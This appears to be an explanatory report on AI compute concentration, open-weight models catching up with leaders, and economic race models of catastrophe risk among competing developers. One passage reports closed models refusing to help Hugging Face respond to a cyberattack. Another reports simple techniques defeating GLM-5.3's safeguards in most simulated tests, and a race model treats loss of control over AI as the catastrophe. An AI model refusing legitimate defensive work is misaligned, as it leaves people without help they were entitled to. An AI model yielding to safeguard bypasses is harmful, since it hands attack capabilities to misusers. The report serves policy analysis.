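OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asked what would happen if both companies kept up that pace from a starting share of 20%. After t years,

share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

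It doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. After five years it would be 84%.

The trend would probably break before then. Suppose the world has 300 units of computing power, of which the two companies use 200 and everyone else uses 100. A year later the world has 900, the two companies use 800, and everyone else still has 100. At that point, a little over four years from the start, all the growth in the world's supply would be going to the two companies. Google, Meta and many other users of AI chips are unlikely to accept that while they can still outbid the two companies for some of the chips.

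The doubling time also depends heavily on the growth rates. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT on Epoch AI's newest data, says the computing power of all chips sold grew only 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the two companies still quadrupled their computing power every year, their share would double in 1.6 years. If they tripled it, doubling would take 4.8 years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar, but a shortage had pushed rental prices up by about 30% by May, so the money may have bought less than threefold growth.

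Comparisons of computing power also depend on the unit. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which is a poor guide to their memory or the speed of connections between them. Epoch AI's newer index estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, and by that measure the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in the same year. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip is equivalent to eight H200s from the previous generation. Two developers with equal totals in H100-equivalents could therefore serve very different numbers of customers. But the index can overestimate performance. In a test with one model, the GB300 achieved about half of the estimated performance.

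The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. The five big owners invested $230 billion that quarter, 118% more than a year before. Epoch AI had expected annual growth closer to 70%. It calculated that once the leading developers had absorbed most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if investment more than doubled every year. Investment is currently growing that fast, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle are already investing more than their operations bring in. Analysts expect the five to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, which might still be less than double the 2026 total.

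### Commercial ties among rivals

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Google agreed to rent a similar amount of computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has a contract for $150 million a month. The three contracts are worth nearly $28 billion a year to SpaceX. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so its laboratory gave up a substantial part of the company's computing power to competing developers.

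Google's price works out at about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than three times what Epoch AI thinks Meta paid under contracts signed in 2025. At such prices, a developer that is behind may earn more by leasing out its chips than by training on them, so the number of frontier developers could shrink without any of them going bankrupt. SpaceX is still competing, though, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

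Other rivals are connected through shares and revenue. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models. In 2025, Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million, or 8% of its revenue, for reselling its models. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI (Mreža, *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom*) and owns roughly a quarter of it (genaipod, *The Money Machine*). Meta has signed a contract to rent computing power from Google.

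These ties make some rivalries milder. For each dollar of profit Microsoft loses to OpenAI, it recovers about 25 cents through its shares. A cloud company that also rents chips to the rival recovers more. The owner of a data centre can presumably also tell how much power a tenant's chips draw, so it knows more about a rival's activity than an outsider would. Both effects support the view that a small group can restrain itself.

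AI chip suppliers earn more when developers train larger models, whichever developer is ahead, so they have little reason to want any of them to slow down. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom also makes custom chips for Google and OpenAI's first custom chip. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count.

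## How fast other developers catch up

Companies with far less computing power than the five leaders can match the leaders' models from a few months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 147 for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4, released six months earlier, used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative.

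Capability lag is the time other developers take to match what the leading models could do. It roughly limits how long the leaders can keep a dangerous capability scarce through their own restraint.

### How a capability spreads

After a developer reaches a new capability with a very expensive training run, the same run soon costs less because chips improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

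Better training methods save even more. On a standard image-recognition test, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together with cheaper chips, this cut the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic said it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost to train two years before.

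Followers have to learn the better methods to catch up. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows the spread of ideas but doesn't stop it, because researchers change employers and other teams make the same discoveries. Denain and Wu point out that knowing something is possible also helps a follower decide where to focus its effort.

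A follower may not need a new base model, the product of the long pre-training stage. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to more post-training. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% between the two versions.

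Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower thus gets some of the benefit of the leader's post-training for the price of the answers. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. Leading developers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

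Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it. Once the model is released, the developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from training the safeguards out of it. Running the largest models is still expensive. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Most users therefore rent access from a hosting company or choose a smaller model. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the best one overall on a widely used index.

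### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues argue that the same gains in efficiency help both followers and leaders. Their model is

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. A given level of performance then takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the most money still reaches each new capability first, while companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals, reach the older ones.

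Together, the rates of improvement for chips and image-recognition methods imply that training costs fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A more recent estimate is for the price of using a model, which also depends on competition and profit margins. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Training costs need not follow prices exactly, but 3.7 is a reasonable rate to use in an example.

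If a leader spends $1 billion to reach a capability, a follower with $100 million can afford it after

t = ln(1,000/100) / ln 3.7 ≈ 1.76 years,

or about 21 months. A follower with $10 million needs three and a half years. Over the same 21 months, efficiency gains make the leader's $1 billion worth ten times as much. If the leader also raises its spending 2.4 times a year, the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs, its next model gets the equivalent of 47 times the original compute. The follower has reached the old capability and is further from the frontier than when it started. To stop falling further behind, its own budget would have to grow 2.4 times a year too, and it would then trail by about 13 months.

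Both effects appeared in cybersecurity in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By late summer an open-weight model could also build sophisticated attacks on its own, but the leading developers had advanced further by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a much better defended network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

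The leaders' advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve it. Dangerous capabilities can have a similar limit. Once a model is good enough to help with an attack, the existence of a better one may make little difference to the victim.

### Measured capability lags

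Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of the closed model it matched. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

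Other studies have used different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short security tasks and a set of simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

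| Measurement | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
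| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Part of the spread comes from the kind of test used. Developers can train for public tests, and the questions can get into training data by accident, so a follower's model may score higher on them than it would on new problems. The private tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

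Lags also differ between skills. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Kimi K3 with AISI and found it significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity, although it came close to them on general indexes. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A developer using distillation can copy only the answers the leading model gives, and safeguards block many requests for working attacks. On AISI's simulated networks, a model must also follow a plan over dozens of steps, so open-weight models may stall there as much from a lack of persistence as from a lack of security skill.

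The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the cybersecurity result as a match with the best closed models from six to seven months before October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so if Barry counted the same way, the lag at release was only four or five months, close to AISI's result for short tasks. The lag grows daily until the next open-weight release and then drops suddenly, so a single measurement can easily mislead.

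Even an accurate estimate of the lag measures only how quickly followers caught up in the past. AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, but warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

Every lag in the table is also measured from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a leader has a capability in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, but the leader has had the capability for six. Followers can hold models back too. Z.ai planned to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for more safety evaluation. The true lag is longer than the measured one whenever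 leaders wait longer than followers.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu used the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai to look for signs that followers learn from the leaders. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work. A follower that knows which ideas worked should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its research compute into final training runs.

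MiniMax's share of 23% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12% is barely above OpenAI's. Z.ai's disclosed spending also leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are hardly enough to settle the question.

The total amounts are more revealing than the shares, because a follower could divide its budget exactly as OpenAI does and still need only a small fraction of the experiments. Excluding final training runs, MiniMax spent about $110 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai about $190 million, while OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI was also working on a wider range of products and on ideas for future models, so copying cannot explain the whole difference.

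The measured lags support the same conclusion. OpenAI's research compute budget was about 23 times Z.ai's. If each year both budgets grew 2.4 times and efficiency improved 3.7 times, Z.ai would trail by about 17 months. But AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Efficiency gains alone could explain a five-month lag only if they were several hundredfold a year. The calculation is crude, since it treats money as the only thing that matters and uses budgets from 2024 and 2025, but the discrepancy is so large that followers are very likely getting a lot from the leaders' work, whether through published research, distillation or knowing what to aim for.

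### What diffusion does to a promise

A leader's promise to withhold a dangerous capability keeps that capability scarce only until someone else releases it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open-weight models.

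OpenAI restricts access to its strongest cybersecurity models too. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals compared one of them with an open-weight model from DeepSeek on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's model completed 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's completed 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

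As capabilities spread, they also reach developers who never made the promise. Z.ai signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu AI, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. The US government's voluntary testing framework does not yet cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So even if a few American developers kept every promise, the public could still get the same capability within a year from a company outside these arrangements.

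Such a short lag makes safety commitments harder to keep. If a leader's policy has an exception for less careful competitors, as Anthropic's earlier policy did, a follower could trigger it about five months after the leader's own model appears. The leader could then reasonably argue that it was losing customers through restraint that no longer protected anyone.

That case is weaker if the leader has restricted access and also stopped training. Followers move quickly partly because someone else has already worked out how to build the model. Limiting access to Mythos Preview kept most outsiders from copying its answers, but they all still knew what it could do. If the leaders paused, followers would have no new model to distil and no proof that the next capability was within reach, so they would probably need longer than the measured lag to reach it, though how much longer is unclear.

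A delay of a few months may also help defenders. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A paper described by Mediafax compared 13 large American firms given early access with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. However, Anthropic had chosen the 13 firms, and the gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China.

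Developers need time to fix flaws after they are found. Z.ai said its security project had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which 53 were public when it announced GLM-5.3. At that point it was still notifying many of the affected projects. Hospitals and small companies can also take a long time to install available fixes. However, some defenders benefit from the spread of capable models. The AI company Hugging Face used an open-weight GLM model while responding to a cyberattack, after closed models refused to help.

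How much a delay helps depends on whether anyone can use it to build a defence. Software companies can fix many flaws in five months. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A delay of a few months would postpone that danger but do little to reduce it.

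## Race models: how the number of rivals affects safety

A frontier developer has a handful of close competitors, and others match its models within months. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races mathematically to find out whether each extra competitor makes the others less careful. In most of these models it does, but the result depends on who bears the losses when something goes wrong and on what competitors can learn about one another.

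### Winning by taking fewer precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work builds on, and a journal version followed in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow a team down:

- Each of n teams draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
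- It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues use e, which they call enmity, for a team's loss when a rival wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They use μ for how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a strong team can take every precaution and still win easily, but if μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions.

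If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we can consider one team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut changes the result only if the team's capability was less than ε below that of its best rival. Wherever the best rival is, the team's own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance of this is about ε/μ. Winning gives the team s and losing gives it (1 − e)s, so a win is worth es more than a loss. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ. The cost arises in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That cost is ε/n. The two balance when

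es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne),

with a maximum of 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

An extra rival lowers the expected harm to a team from its own corner-cutting, because a team suffers from its carelessness only if it wins, and each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time. The gain from cutting corners does not depend on the number of teams.

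That reasoning holds only if the losers' precautions don't matter. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the losing side's AI can cause harm too. For plausible parameter values, the race became more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grew. This is because losers tend to be weaker competitors that take fewer precautions, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

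In the formula for s, n and e appear only as a product, so halving e offsets a doubling of n. One way to reduce e is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate a share τ of any enormous profit from AI. Losing is then less bad because the winner keeps less, and e is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Here d is 0 if a team values the donations as much as its own profit and 1 if it values them no more than a disaster. If teams pledge half their profit and d is 0.4, e falls from 1 to 0.625. Five teams then choose s = 0.64, and the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 36%.

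One version of the pledge would take effect only once every rival had signed. Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But the winner might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Shareholdings such as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI presumably reduce e similarly, without relying on a promise.

### What competitors know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs just enough speed to make overtaking pointless. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level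 of safety, again capped at 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the probability of disaster is 70%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the two-team race more dangerous. Without it, both teams take full precautions. A leader that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer, but one that learns it is far ahead cannot take more than it already does.

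Adding teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The danger of public information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery and colleagues instead assumed that a small lead only improves a competitor's odds. Public knowledge was then often safer than private knowledge, because competitors who learned they were far apart competed less hard. Frontier AI has probably been closer to their model so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both built large businesses without either gaining a lasting lead.

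Pause commitments depend instead on information about whether a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm weighs the percentage increase in its profits from going slightly further against the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk is larger than the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

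If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If each finds out too slowly, they may instead never stop, which makes disaster certain. If trust is so low that each firm thinks the other would probably never stop, they always race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

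Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed. Their statements fit Fudenberg and Koh's account of a high-risk race, though neither man gave anything up by making them.

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Tied firms can both pause while their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, but they race once it is far ahead, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. A pause is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early. Racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

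### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Precautions take money and computing power as well as time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

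If the same total resources, including computing power, are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, is that "other firms are racing." A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rivals. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds everyone.

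In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

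### Gan's model: a prize for speed and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster development leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them.

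Two forces make developers go faster than they would if they chose their speed together. One, which Gan calls the contest, is that arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a large commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Some developer wins the prize however fast the group moves, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of the race.

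He calls the other one the hazard externality. When one of three developers speeds up, it raises the risk to all three businesses equally but counts only the risk to its own.

Suppose a one-month delay by every developer would lower the total hazard by V. With N developers, one that delays alone lowers it by only V/N. In exchange, it gives up r, the cost of waiting a month for its rewards, and κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. A racing developer therefore accepts the delay only if

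V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Now suppose a common rule binds every developer at once and sets the pace that maximises their combined payoff. No developer loses ground to the others, and the delay is worthwhile if V ≥ r. With three developers, r = 0.25% a month and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25% a month under the common rule and 8.3% a month in a race, which is 33 times as high.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
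|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The racing threshold rises with the number of developers, from 5.0% a month for two to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. It rises because each developer counts a smaller share of the harm it adds and has more rivals from which to take the prize.

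These figures assume that a newcomer does not add to the total hazard at a given pace. If every developer adds its own fixed hazard, the threshold peaks at three developers and then falls slightly, to 8.0% for four. In that version, a fourth developer makes the others slightly more careful but also adds another source of danger, and Gan found that total risk still rose with each added developer, up to five.

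In Gan's model, newcomers bring their own computing power, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they divide an existing pool. Newcomers raise the risk in both, which supports the conclusion more strongly than either model would alone, although both assume a large reward for being first.

### One developer's restraint

In Gan's three-developer model, if one developer cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. The restrained developer removes most of its own contribution to the danger, but the other two still do research at a very dangerous pace.

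When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their response depends on the number of developers, N, the value of the prize, Π, and the value that a developer keeps whether or not it wins, B. For small changes in pace, rivals slow down if Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 15 for five, so one developer's restraint is more likely to spread in a very small group. In Gan's main example, Π/B is 3, exactly the threshold for three developers.

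Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, rivals respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. Nobody has measured the size of the prize well enough to tell which response is more likely, so the models only weakly support the hope that one firm's commitment will make others more careful.

A voluntary promise by all three developers to keep to the common pace would not last in Gan's model either. At that pace, a month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing developer requires, so each would gain by speeding up again. However, his developers choose their pace only once, so the model leaves out the possibility that rivals would punish one that broke its promise.

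Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on the speed of development. Each signatory still gains as much from going faster, so the race does not slow. The accord's audits could still lower the risk if they led to more safety work. To estimate by how much, Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% when a common rule also limited the pace. Racing developers offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The calculation estimates what extra safety research could achieve without a speed limit, not how well the audits would work.

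### Complete openness

Gan's other remedy is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the shared frontier, bringing the rewards closer for everyone and endangering everyone in the same proportion. A developer would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit and choose the same pace as under a common rule.

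In practice, developers are much less open than this. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, which restores some of the race. An open-weight release shares even less, because the developer publishes a finished model and can keep its current research private. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the model does not count the harm that criminals could do with published research. His result is good reason to think that secrecy intensifies a race, but it gives little support for recommending that developers publish everything.

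### Scenarios, not measurements

The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe are inputs to Gan's model. He took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 69 months is an output that depends on those choices. All these numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the risk or the value of a head start.

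| Changed assumption | Probability of catastrophe, three racing developers | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Risk at full speed set to 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Takeoff period at full speed set to 36 months | 75% | 4% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's final value, not half | 49% | 6% |
| Safety knowledge builds up 25% faster | 66% | 5% |
| Safety knowledge builds up 25% more slowly | 89% | 7% |

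A common rule is much safer in every row, but the relative importance of the two forces is less certain. In the main scenario, removing the contest cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but having each developer count all of the harm from its own research cuts it to 33%. Either change removes most of the danger because the forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but only 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

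The fit fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ then leads developers to spend exactly half of their computing power on research.

The model's results also all depend on delay making AI safer. Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps building up, half of it without any dedicated computing power. If it did not, a longer takeoff period would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and he leaves customer income out of developers' decisions. A rule that cut research to 0.06% of computing power for almost six years is hard to imagine in practice. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most twelve months, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 47%.

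### Who pays for an accident

Competition can also encourage safety when the company that causes an accident loses money from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The harms are ordinary ones, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that lose the agency money or damage its reputation. Extra safety training makes them rarer.

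A business that reduces its accident costs can sell more cheaply and take customers from its competitors. In Tsoy's equations, when two businesses sell fairly close substitutes (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), one that cuts its costs gains a third more sales than it would if its rival also made the same cut. Competing businesses therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But the developer may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Minimum safety standards raise spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

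Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so his result does not contradict Gan's. An agency loses customers when its own chatbot gives bad advice, but a catastrophe harms every company equally, so careful developers gain no advantage over careless ones.

Competition can also make companies wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. An early release wins market share but shows the other firm whether similar technology is safe. If the chance of a fault is fairly low, both may release too early. If it is higher, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even when both releasing early would maximise their combined profit. At very high risk, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. The case for releasing early assumes that a firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe,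 which developers cannot do with open-weight models.

Vipra and Korinek argue that a few large producers may take better account of the safety risks they create, because they face less pressure to release products quickly and cut safety research. Gan's formula gives the same result in the extreme case of a single developer, where the racing threshold becomes r, as under a common rule. In his main scenario, a merger that left two developers instead of three would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

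But even a monopolist bears only part of the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm's release decision matches society's interest when the ratio of harm it doesn't pay for to harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, for example, the firm must pay for a quarter of any harm. If it pays for less, it will be too willing to release early. In a catastrophe that cost many times what the firm could pay, its share would probably be much smaller than a quarter.

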